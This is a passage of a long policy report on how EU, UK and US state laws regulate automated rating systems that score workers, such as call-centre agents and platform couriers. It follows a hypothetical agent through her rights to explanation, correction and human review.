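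Foodinho gave each rider an "excellence score" based on customer and restaurant ratings, the number of deliveries, and work at busy times. Riders with higher scores could book shifts earlier. Deliveroo ranked riders by whether they turned up for the sessions they had booked and how often they worked at peak times. Neither company had properly told its riders how its system worked. The authority ordered Foodinho to check that its data were accurate and relevant, give riders a way to reach a person and contest a score, and prevent customer ratings from having discriminatory effects.

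The authority considered the score's effect on Foodinho's riders significant because it gave or denied them access to work, so riders were protected even if they kept their accounts. Irene's employer has a similar system, which lets the best-rated agents choose their shifts first. But the riders' income depended directly on the shifts they got, whereas Irene has a salary, so a court might find the effect on her less serious.

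### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive turns much of this case law into explicit rules for companies such as Uber and Deliveroo. Its rules on automated systems generally cover self-employed people as well as employees. A platform must tell them which automated systems monitor or make decisions about them, what data these systems use (including customer ratings), and which factors matter most. It must provide this information by the first working day and before any important change.

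Platform workers also have a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or "supported", so it doesn't matter whether the decision was solely automated. If the platform restricts or closes an account or refuses payment, it must give its reasons in writing. The worker can ask for a review, and a person must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account.

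The directive also prohibits platforms from using automated systems to process certain data:

- data on a worker's emotional or psychological state
- private conversations, including those with workers' representatives
- data collected while the person is not working or offering to work
- data used to predict whether someone will join a union or exercise another fundamental right
- data used to infer traits such as ethnic origin, health or political opinions

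Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian article based on reporting by EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it. According to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports unions' warnings that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

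The delay matters because workers generally cannot enforce an EU directive against a private company until their country passes a law to implement it. So a courier in Berlin still has to rely on the GDPR and German employment law.

### Extending the rights to all workers

The directive does not cover Irene, because an electricity supplier is not a digital labour platform. A courier in Tallinn can now demand a written answer about a closed account within two weeks, while a call centre agent in the same city first has to argue about whether her supervisor's signature reflected a real review. The difference is hard to justify on technical grounds, since both employers may use similar scores.

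In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management for all workers. It wanted employers to tell workers about these systems and explain decisions on request, and people to make the final decision on matters such as dismissal, discipline and pay. The Parliament cannot propose legislation itself, so the vote gave workers no new rights. The Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* page mentions guidance on algorithmic management alongside the Platform Work Directive. Guidance may help an employer apply the GDPR, but Irene could not enforce that guidance in court. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems.

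### Objections and replies

Critics of Article 22 point out that it protects workers only from significant decisions. A dismissal clearly qualifies and a comment on one call does not, but most consequences of a rating fall in between. The CJEU has not decided whether a lost bonus or a weaker annual grade is enough. A bonus promised by contract would probably count, because the score would then determine a legal entitlement. If the bonus were discretionary, Irene would have to show that losing it seriously affects her. Supporters can cite the Foodinho decision and the lasting cost of a smaller pay rise. It would be clearer if the law listed the decisions that count, as the Platform Work Directive partly does.

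Employers also object to the cost. An agent who takes 40 calls a day produces about 800 recordings a month, and many contain customers' names, addresses and bank details, which somebody may have to remove before Irene can have copies. Asking only for the calls that lost points would reduce the cost considerably, and the GDPR already lets employers refuse clearly excessive requests. Review also has benefits. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. The companies later cleared nearly half of those workers. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, but the result suggests that mistakes are common enough to be worth checking for. However, experiments give reasons to doubt that reviewers reliably notice wrong scores.

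The trade-secret objection has two parts. Vendors fear that competitors will copy their methods, but the CJEU's procedure largely deals with this because a regulator can examine a method without publishing it. Employers also fear that workers will manipulate a score once they understand it. This risk depends on how much detail workers are given. If Irene learns that an identity check is worth 20 points, she will probably make more identity checks, which is what her employer wants. If she learns the exact words the software searches for, she may recite them without checking anything. Explaining the criteria is therefore less risky than publishing the full rules.

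Individual rights cannot fully answer the objection that one worker cannot see a pattern, since Irene has no right to her colleagues' files. Workers can pool their data, as Uber's drivers did, and the GDPR allows a non-profit organisation to complain on behalf of many people. The complaint that led to the Uber fine was made on behalf of 171 French drivers. But this takes organisation and expert help, which staff at most call centres lack. Access requests are therefore better at correcting one person's score than at finding a fault that affects everyone.

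### The British change and the proposed EU change

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The old rule prohibited significant decisions made solely by automated systems unless an exception applied. The new rule generally permits them if the employer has a lawful basis for using the data and provides safeguards. The employer must tell the worker about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

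A British employer could therefore let software issue Irene's warning without showing that automation was necessary or that she had consented. She could still ask for a person to review it afterwards, but her protection would depend much more on her asking, and a worker who fears for her job may not ask. The act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so the safeguards would still apply if a supervisor signed the warning without considering it.

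In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which companies may make solely automated decisions, and would specify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. An employer with 5,000 agents could then argue more easily that it needs software to calculate and award monthly bonuses, although it would still have to offer human intervention.

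The same package would let companies refuse access requests, or charge for them, if people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. This could affect workers more than the change to Article 22, because many of them request their data to prepare for a dispute about pay or dismissal. If an employer could treat such a request as abuse, Irene might lose access to the transcripts she needs to contest her warning. The Parliament and the member states' governments must agree before any of these changes become law.

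## What American state laws now give a rated worker

No federal law gives American employees a general right to see a rating or have a person reconsider it, so a worker's rights depend largely on her state. California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", deals most directly with the consequences of a low rating. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), three lawyers at DLA Piper, noted in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other state bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone.

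### What SB 947 requires

The act covers computational processes that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score. The output must assist or replace human judgement and materially affect people. If Irene worked in a California call centre, her monthly score of 74.3 would qualify. School districts count as employers, so the act would also protect a teacher whose district wanted to dismiss her over a value-added score.

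An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision. According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), a page from a legislation-tracking service, the reviewer can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as work samples, personnel files and witness interviews. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

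An employer that relied primarily on a system must also give the employee a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must mention the system and the human review, name someone she can contact, and explain that the employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights. It does not have to include her score or the reasons for it. If she asks, the employer must provide a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used. The act sets no deadline for providing this description and does not entitle her to a copy of the data. An older California law lets employees inspect and copy personnel records about their performance, although an employer could argue that call recordings are not part of those records.

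The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the act. Once they show that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The clause that sets this burden refers to "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions, while the main duties refer to discipline and termination. The mismatch looks like a leftover from an earlier draft, but an employer could try to use it in a dismissal case.

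Each violation of SB 947 carries a $500 civil penalty. If a supervisor earning $40 an hour needs two hours to review a dismissal, the review costs $80. An employer that considered only the penalty would save money by skipping reviews if its chance of getting caught were below 16% (80 ÷ 500). Enforcers can also seek injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees, which are a stronger deterrent. The Business Software Alliance noted that amendments had removed workers' right to sue under the bill. Workers may still try California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue for some labour-law penalties on the state's behalf, though the bill does not mention it.

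The act does not apply to workers whose union contract explicitly waives it, sets their pay and conditions, and "provides protection from algorithmic management". The act does not specify how strong that protection must be.

### From a lost bonus to a dismissal

In a hypothetical case, Irene scores 74.3 in August 2027 and loses a $300 bonus. In September she scores below 75 again and gets a written warning. Her scores stay low, and in December her employer dismisses her.

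SB 947 gives Irene very little protection in August. Her employer does not have to check the score, tell her about the system or describe her data. Only the act's general prohibitions apply, because they cover every use of a system. An employer may not use one to violate employment or civil-rights law, to infer a protected characteristic such as ancestry, or to predict that a worker will exercise her legal rights and penalise her for it. If the software marked Irene down because it predicted that she would complain about unpaid overtime, the act would protect her bonus. If it only misheard her because of her accent, she would have to show that its errors violated another law, such as California's civil-rights regulations.

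It is less clear whether the September warning counts as "disciplinary", because the act does not define the term. A written warning normally would, but an employer could call the same document a "coaching plan" and argue that it was training.

In December the main duties apply if the employer relied primarily on Irene's score. A supervisor might listen to 20 of her calls and find that the transcripts had missed some of her checks of callers' identities. The employer could then no longer use the score to dismiss her. But the act also lets the supervisor corroborate the score with the data that produced it. If he reads the faulty transcripts instead of listening to the calls, he will find the same checks missing and confirm the mistake. A manager's appraisal can also corroborate the score, and the act does not require the manager to write it before seeing the score.

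Even a careful review in December does not restore Irene's August bonus. *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the same problem at a company whose AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. The drivers wrongly lost their eligibility for a bonus. Under SB 947 as signed, the company would not have to review those ratings unless it also used them to discipline or dismiss the drivers.

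The notice has a similar weakness, because the employer first judges whether its reliance on the score was "primary". If it decides the score was only one factor, it sends no notice, and Irene may never learn that the score contributed to her dismissal. The employer's burden of proof helps her only after someone has started a case.

### California's privacy regulations

The California Privacy Protection Agency has adopted regulations that cover more of the decisions that follow from a rating, including those on pay, promotion and work assignments. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The regulations apply when a business uses technology to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

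The regulations apply if payroll software automatically withholds Irene's bonus. Her employer must tell her beforehand how it will use the technology, and she can ask for an explanation of the logic and the result. The state's privacy act also lets her request a copy of her data and correct inaccuracies. Employers must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person. But pay decisions are exempt from the opt-out if the technology works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate, so Irene might not get an appeal.

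The privacy regulations do not apply if a qualified supervisor properly reviews every bonus. If a supervisor only rereads the transcripts before a dismissal, his review might satisfy SB 947's corroboration rule but not count as "human involvement" under the regulations, because he has not considered any other relevant information. His employer would then have to follow both sets of rules. The regulations apply only to for-profit businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as a minimum annual revenue, while SB 947 also covers public employers and small firms.

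### The SB 7 veto and the dispute over SB 947

SB 947 replaced SB 7, which the legislature passed in 2025 and Newsom vetoed that October. He thought SB 7 imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on employers using even harmless tools, and he wanted to see how the privacy regulations worked before adding to them. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote both bills, dropped from SB 947 the duty to notify workers before using a system, the rules for job applicants and a limit on the use of customer ratings.

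Legislators narrowed the bill again after the committee analysed it in June 2026. The June version covered independent contractors and would have given workers a copy of up to 12 months of the data used against them. On request, employers would also have had to disclose the system's output, the vendor's name and any completed impact assessment. The reviewer would have had to conduct an "independent investigation". The later change to corroboration probably matters most to Irene, because it allows a supervisor to rely on the faulty transcripts. The signed act refers only to employees, so app-based drivers who work as contractors may have no protection.

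Business groups still opposed it. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reported that the California Chamber of Commerce objected to "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". The Business Software Alliance pointed out that the privacy agency had considered and rejected covering technology that was a "key factor" in a human decision. The Alliance argued that "primarily relies upon" revived a similar standard without defining it, before anyone had seen how the agency's rules worked in practice.

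A coalition of unions and privacy groups replied that the bill let employers keep using automated systems if a person checked decisions that could cost someone a job. They cited Resume Builder's figures on managers who let AI decide without human input, but these figures are weak evidence of how many dismissals software decides. The coalition's case is stronger on the privacy regulations, which do not apply once a qualified person has reviewed the decision. During the agency's rulemaking, some commenters warned that employers could keep a nominal reviewer while relying heavily on the software.

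The industry is right that "primarily" is vague. If a supervisor gives equal weight to a score and a customer's complaint, neither side can be sure whether SB 947 applies. A cautious employer can avoid the problem by having someone corroborate every dismissal in which a score played a part, which costs little compared with replacing an employee. The overlap is also smaller than the alliance feared, because an employer that follows SB 947's notice rules can skip substantially similar notices under other state laws, except those in the privacy regulations.

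Politics may also explain why Newsom signed the second bill. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions had warned that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support for a presidential campaign, and that he signed seven. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center calls the new laws a breakthrough but says much more remains to be done.

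### The end of AB 1018

Another California bill, AB 1018, would have done more about Irene's August bonus. The employment decisions it covered included "performance evaluation," pay, promotion and work schedules. The August 2026 text in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) required employers to notify people that a system was in use. If a decision went against someone, the employer had 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in it. The person could then ask which of their characteristics the system had measured and which factors had disproportionately affected the result, and could appeal. A material reduction in pay counted as an adverse outcome, so Irene would have had a good argument that the bill covered her bonus.

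In September 2025 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the author of AB 1018, postponed the bill to allow more talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents, LAist reported. It returned the following August in a much narrower form, according to the Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026). On 30 August the Senate moved it to third reading, the stage before a final vote. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026) lists no action on it for 31 August or 1 September, when both houses adjourned for the session. The bill therefore failed without a final vote, and supporters will have to introduce a new one.

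### Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois

Colorado's 2024 act would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and most to have a risk-management programme and assess the impact of their high-risk systems every year. SB 26-189, which replaced it in May 2026, drops those duties and focuses on informing the person affected. It applies when a system materially influences a consequential decision, so an employer cannot avoid it by having a supervisor sign off on the result. After an adverse outcome, a worker can learn what role the system played, correct factual errors in her data and request human review.

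If Colorado treated Irene's lost bonus as an adverse outcome, she would have more rights there in August than SB 947 would give her in California. She could point out that a colleague had taken calls under her login and ask a person to review the result. But nobody would have to test whether the software made more mistakes with her accent than with others.

Connecticut's SB 5 mainly requires notice. From October 2027, employers must tell workers when they use automated technology to make or materially influence an employment decision, and what kinds of personal data it analyses. Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell employees when they use AI for decisions such as promotion, discipline and discharge. In either state, Irene would learn that a system existed, but neither law gives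 her a way to correct an error unrelated to discrimination.

| | California SB 947 | California privacy regulations | Colorado SB 26-189 | Connecticut SB 5 | Illinois HB 3773 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sole or primary reliance for discipline or dismissal | Significant decision, including on pay or promotion, without human involvement | System materially influences a consequential decision | Technology makes or materially influences an employment decision | AI use in decisions such as promotion, discipline or discharge |
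| Notice | With the decision, if reliance was primary | Before use | At the time of use and after an adverse outcome | Before the decision | That the employer uses AI |
| Explanation | Description of the worker's own data, on request | Logic and result, on request | The decision and the system's role in it | Purpose and kinds of data | None |
| Correction | No separate right, but employer may not use output that its reviewer finds wrong | Yes, under the state privacy act | Yes, for factual errors | None | None |
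| Appeal | None | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | Human review where commercially reasonable | None | None |
| Enforcement | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | Privacy agency and attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Department of Human Rights and discrimination lawsuits |
| Start date | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 October 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

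### Federal pre-emption

Congress can pre-empt (override) state laws, and the Trump administration wants it to pre-empt much of the states' AI regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal law to pre-empt them, and its listed exceptions included child safety but not employment.

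In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to block the 2024 act. In *xAI v. Weiser*, the company argued among other things that the act violated its freedom of speech. The Justice Department joined the case and argued that the act violated equal protection, because its ban on algorithmic discrimination made an exception for efforts to increase diversity. Colorado replaced the act before a court ruled on these arguments. The lawsuit may have added to the pressure on legislators, but the state had postponed the act before xAI sued.

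SB 947 would be harder to challenge on the same grounds. It regulates how employers discipline and dismiss people, a subject that states have long controlled, and it does not require a developer to change its model. An employer could still challenge the notice requirement as compelled speech, though courts usually treat short factual disclosures leniently. The act is severable, so the ban on sole reliance could survive if a court struck down the notice requirement.

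An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, and Congress has passed no statute pre-empting these laws. The White House still favours self-regulation. WilmerHale noted that AI executives met Trump in Washington to endorse that approach in the same week that Newsom signed SB 947. If Congress passed a broad pre-emption law before July 2027, SB 947's duties might never take effect. Such a law would be less likely to displace ordinary discrimination and dismissal laws, which do not single out AI.

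## The view that rating systems should be regulated before use: the EU AI Act

Supporters of regulation before use want the vendor and the employer to find a system's faults before it rates anyone, because a right to challenge a rating helps only workers who have already been rated and who use the right. The EU already requires makers of goods such as toys and medical devices to show that their products are safe before selling them. The AI Act extends this approach to software that could harm people's rights as well as their health.

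The argument is largely that one fault can harm many people but produce few complaints. Suppose a vendor sells the software that scores Irene's calls to 50 call centres with 400 agents each. One agent in ten has an accent like hers, and transcription errors take a point a month off the scores of these 2,000 agents. If that point puts one in 20 of them below a cut-off, 100 agents lose a bonus. If one in ten of those complains, the 50 employers receive ten complaints between them, and each looks like an isolated dispute. The vendor could have found the fault before the first sale by checking a few hundred transcripts against the recordings.

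The European Commission argues on its *AI Act* page that existing law provides some protection but not enough, because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system produced a particular result. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2025), in *AI at Work*, cite a Commission survey in which workers overwhelmingly supported rules on AI in the workplace, although that support does not show that they prefer regulation before use.

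### Which rating systems are high-risk

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes few or no duties on most AI systems and bans a few uses, including most emotion recognition at work. Companies may sell and use a third group, high-risk systems, if the systems meet certain requirements. Annex III lists many high-risk systems by purpose. Point 4(b) covers systems intended for decisions about the terms of work, promotion or termination, and systems that allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits. It also covers systems intended "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of persons in such relationships", meaning working relationships, including those of self-employed people on platforms.

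In May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation of this wording in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Commission reads "monitor and evaluate" as "monitor or evaluate", and it does not require the result to affect pay or any other contractual term. Performance includes quantity, such as deliveries per hour, and quality, such as appraisals and rankings that go into an employee's file. The system that scores Irene's calls would therefore be high-risk even if her employer never tied a bonus to the scores. Adding a supervisor would not change that, because the classification depends on the system's purpose.

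The act covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. This excludes a formula that multiplies Irene's three averages by fixed weights and a program that only adds up a warehouse worker's scans, but the software that transcribes and marks Irene's calls does infer. The Commission would assess linked AI components as one system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, so a vendor could not avoid the rules by selling transcription and scoring as separate modules.

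The draft also excludes some tools that help workers do their jobs from the high-risk category. A pop-up that reminds Irene to check a caller's identity would not be high-risk if only she saw the alert and the vendor had not designed it to make her work faster. If the same alerts went to her supervisor, the tool could become a monitoring system.

### The exceptions and why profiling defeats them

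Under Article 6(3), a vendor may treat a system on the list as not high-risk if it is intended for one of these tasks:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders
- improving the result of something a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in people's past decisions, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
- preparing material for a later assessment

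None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people. The act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, so the exceptions cover almost no system that evaluates an employee, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out. They can still cover tools that handle appraisals without evaluating anyone. For example, the Commission would exempt a program that checks officials' past decisions for inconsistencies, but not if their employer also used it to evaluate them in annual appraisals.

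### Four appraisal tools

A tool that corrects an appraisal's grammar is the clearest example of an exempt system. In the Commission's example, managers at a consultancy finish their promotion reports, including the ratings, before a writing assistant improves the language and flags possibly biased wording. The assistant only improves completed work, and the managers then check the result. If a manager typed in a few notes and the assistant wrote the appraisal, there would be no completed human assessment to improve.

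The guidelines give no example of a tool that summarises feedback. Their closest example is a program that organises monthly attendance records into reports without scoring or flagging anyone, which the Commission treats as preparatory. A tool that grouped colleagues' comments by date and left their words unchanged would probably count as preparatory too. But if it condensed 12 comments about Irene into "reliable but slow with complaints", it would be selecting from the comments and describing her performance. That looks like an evaluation, and probably profiling, so the vendor should expect the tool to be high-risk.

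On the Commission's reading, a tool that proposes a rating is high-risk because its output is a specific evaluation of one person, which the draft distinguishes from general background information. The manager's ability to reject the proposed rating does not make the tool preparatory.

Systems that rank staff are also high-risk. The Commission says that scoring or ranking goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and gives the example of a scheduling system that ranks workers by punctuality, customer ratings and willingness to accept shifts. The highest-ranked workers get the most important shifts, much as Irene's best-rated colleagues choose their shifts first.

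A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify, because its vendor may not have designed it for any of these tasks. Under the European Commission's draft, it would be high-risk if the vendor presented it as suitable for almost anything and did not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements showed managers rating their staff. If the vendor did exclude such uses and an employer used the chatbot to propose ratings anyway, the employer could take on the vendor's legal duties under Article 25. Those duties include documenting and testing the chatbot, and in principle they could apply even if managers had started using it without the company's permission.

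The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation ended on 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have published it by early December, so the treatment of these tools could still change.

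### What the vendor must do

The vendor, which the act calls the provider, has most of the duties. An employer that builds its own system is a provider too. The articles on design and testing appear in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act. Applied to call-scoring software, the duties might look like this:

| Duty | What the vendor of call-scoring software might do |
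|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable harms, such as accent errors that cost agents their bonuses, and reduce them |
| Data (Article 10) | Use recordings that represent the agents it will score, and examine them for bias |
| Documentation (Article 11) | Record how the system works and meets the requirements, so that an authority can check |
| Logging (Article 12) | Make the system record events automatically, so that someone can trace a fault |
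| Instructions (Article 13) | Tell employers how accurate the system is and what makes it less accurate, such as a noisy line |
| Oversight (Article 14) | Enable supervisors to understand, ignore or reverse a score, and make them aware of the risk of relying on it too much |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and maintain it |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Check before sale that the system meets all these requirements |

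Testing must take place before the system goes on the market, using measures and thresholds that the vendor has set in advance. The choice of threshold can decide the outcome. If the software misses an identity check on 1% of calls by most agents but on 10% of calls by the one agent in ten with Irene's accent, the overall error rate is:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

The software would pass a test that allowed a 2% error rate across all calls, but it would fail if the vendor applied that limit to each accent separately. The act requires an examination for bias and thresholds suited to the system's purpose, so an authority could object to a test that used only the average. But the act does not specify an acceptable error rate.

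A vendor may need to know agents' ethnic origin to test for this kind of bias, but the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The act allows vendors to use it when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards such as access limits and deletion. A 2026 amendment extended this permission to employers. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment does not require anyone to test for bias.

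The vendor of an employment system carries out the conformity assessment itself, signs a declaration that the product complies, and registers it in an EU database. Among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones can require an assessment by an outside body.

### What the employer must do

The employer, or "deployer", must follow the vendor's instructions and monitor how the system performs. According to *Article 26* in the European Commission's online guide to the act, the people who oversee the system need competence, training, authority and support. Irene's supervisor would have to know that transcripts can contain errors and be free to overrule them. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. If the employer has reason to think the system poses a risk to workers' rights, it must stop using the system and inform the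 vendor and the authorities.

The employer must keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is shorter than the year an annual appraisal covers, so if Irene receives her grade in December, the logs from February could already be gone. An employer that appraises staff annually therefore has a good reason to keep the logs for more than a year, though data-protection law also limits how long it can keep personal data.

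Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives. It must also inform people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. Irene would learn from these notices that software scores her calls, but the article does not require them to include her score, the weights or the error rate. The article does not give workers a veto either, though other European and national laws may require the employer to consult their representatives.

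### Explanations and rights assessments

Article 86 would let Irene ask her employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The European Commission's *Article 86* covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if they are not solely automated. If a supervisor listened to three calls and then relied on Irene's score to issue a warning, the employer would still owe her an explanation. But the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

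The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an analysis arguing that the right may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. It could still help workers when an employer says that a supervisor made the decision. It does not let Irene correct the score or have someone review it, so she would still need her GDPR rights to get and dispute the transcripts.

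The act also requires some organisations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Under Article 27, they must identify who could be affected, what harm could occur, how people will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong. For employment systems, this duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services. A state school that used software to rate its teachers would have to do this assessment. Irene's electricity supplier could argue that it is exempt, because the act does not clearly say whether selling electricity counts as a public service.

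Most private employers would still have to do an assessment, because the GDPR requires a data-protection impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk to people. Systematic scoring of employees will often meet that test. The employer must use the information from the vendor to prepare the assessment.

### The delay to December 2027

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Parliament and Council adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. According to its preamble, the postponement was due to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, and keeping the original date could have significantly increased costs.

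A vendor that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the law. The standards could also answer practical questions, such as how to measure accuracy for different groups. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

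The regulation is also lenient on older systems. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of its call-scoring software before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. An employer could first buy that model in 2029 and still fall outside the rules. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but it has no end date for systems sold to private employers.

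This gives vendors a reason to release products early and then avoid major changes. Replacing the speech-recognition model might reduce the errors with Irene's accent, but it might also count as a significant change and make every duty apply at once. The exemption may matter less for online software that vendors redesign often. Its effect will depend largely on which updates the authorities consider significant.

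The ban on emotion recognition at work and the GDPR already apply, but Irene's employer does not yet have to keep logs or notify her under the AI Act. It is less clear whether she can rely on Article 86. It belongs to a part of the act that the regulation did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But an employer could argue that no system in Annex III is legally high-risk until the classification rules take effect in December 2027, or that the exemption for older systems covers the whole act, including Article 86. Until a court decides, the GDPR gives Irene a safer basis for demanding an explanation.

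### Whether vendors can assess themselves

Critics object that a vendor decides whether its product is high-risk and, if so, whether it complies, even though both decisions affect its costs and sales. A vendor could describe an appraisal tool as a "summary assistant", claim the preparatory exception and avoid the test that would reveal its accent errors. The act requires vendors that claim an exception to document their reasoning and register the system. The 2026 regulation kept those duties but removed the short summary of the reasons from the public registration, so unions and journalists will find it harder to spot a doubtful claim.

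Supporters reply that authorities can demand the full assessment and reclassify the product. Breaches of the main duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. Written tests also create evidence that a vendor would struggle to explain away later. This defence is reasonable if authorities regularly ask for the files. It is too early to assume they will do so regularly, since the EU has just postponed the duties partly because national authorities were not ready. Outside auditors could provide another check, but they can also miss faults if they get too little data.

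The narrow exceptions may tempt vendors to avoid the rules, but broader ones would leave more workers unprotected. The Commission's draft guidelines block several obvious ways of avoiding the rules because they cover both what a product does and how the vendor advertises it. The ban on exempting profiling is especially useful because a vendor cannot avoid the rules by calling a score "advice". Feedback summaries remain the most likely source of disputes, and the final guidelines would be more useful with an example.

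### What a vendor's test can miss

A vendor can measure transcription errors, but it may not know how an employer will use the results. A perfect transcript would not correct the weights and cut-off that Irene's employer chose, or the routing that sends her the longest calls. Article 9 limits the vendor's risk management to problems it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

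The employer's duties to follow the instructions, check the data it controls and monitor the results cover part of this gap. If the vendor warns that speed scores are comparable only between agents with similar calls, Irene's employer would struggle to defend a comparison that ignored how calls were routed. But the act does not directly require a private employer to show that its weights measure good service or that its cut-off is fair. Extending the fundamental-rights assessment to every employer that uses ratings for pay, discipline or dismissal would address those choices more directly.

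Focusing on vendors still has a practical advantage, because usually only the vendor can retrain the model, and one correction can help agents at all 50 call centres. The employers are better placed to test the choices they make afterwards.

### Who pays for testing

Testing and documentation cost money, and vendors will pass at least some of that cost on to employers. Small vendors may find the fixed costs hardest to bear. To ease this burden, the 2026 regulation lets more companies, including many with up to 749 employees, use simpler documentation forms. Critics can fairly object that companies had to prepare for years without most of the standards meant to explain how to comply.

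The burden of testing depends heavily on how many workers a system rates. If testing costs €200,000 and the software scores 20,000 agents, the cost is €10 per agent. If one employer builds a similar system for 200 agents, the same test costs €1,000 per agent. That employer might reasonably decide to buy a tested product or go back to having supervisors listen to calls.

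## The view that workers should bargain over rating systems collectively

Trade unions regard the rules of a rating system as terms of work, like wages and hours. These rules include whether speed should count for 30% of Irene's score and whether a 74.3 should cost her a bonus. A vendor can test whether its software recognises Irene's speech correctly, but no test can settle what the rules should be. Unions want employers to negotiate over whether to rate people, on what measures and with what consequences, and they argue that only an organised workforce can refuse a system or change it. Irene's employer can replace her if she alone refuses to work under the software, but it cannot easily replace 400 agents who refuse together.

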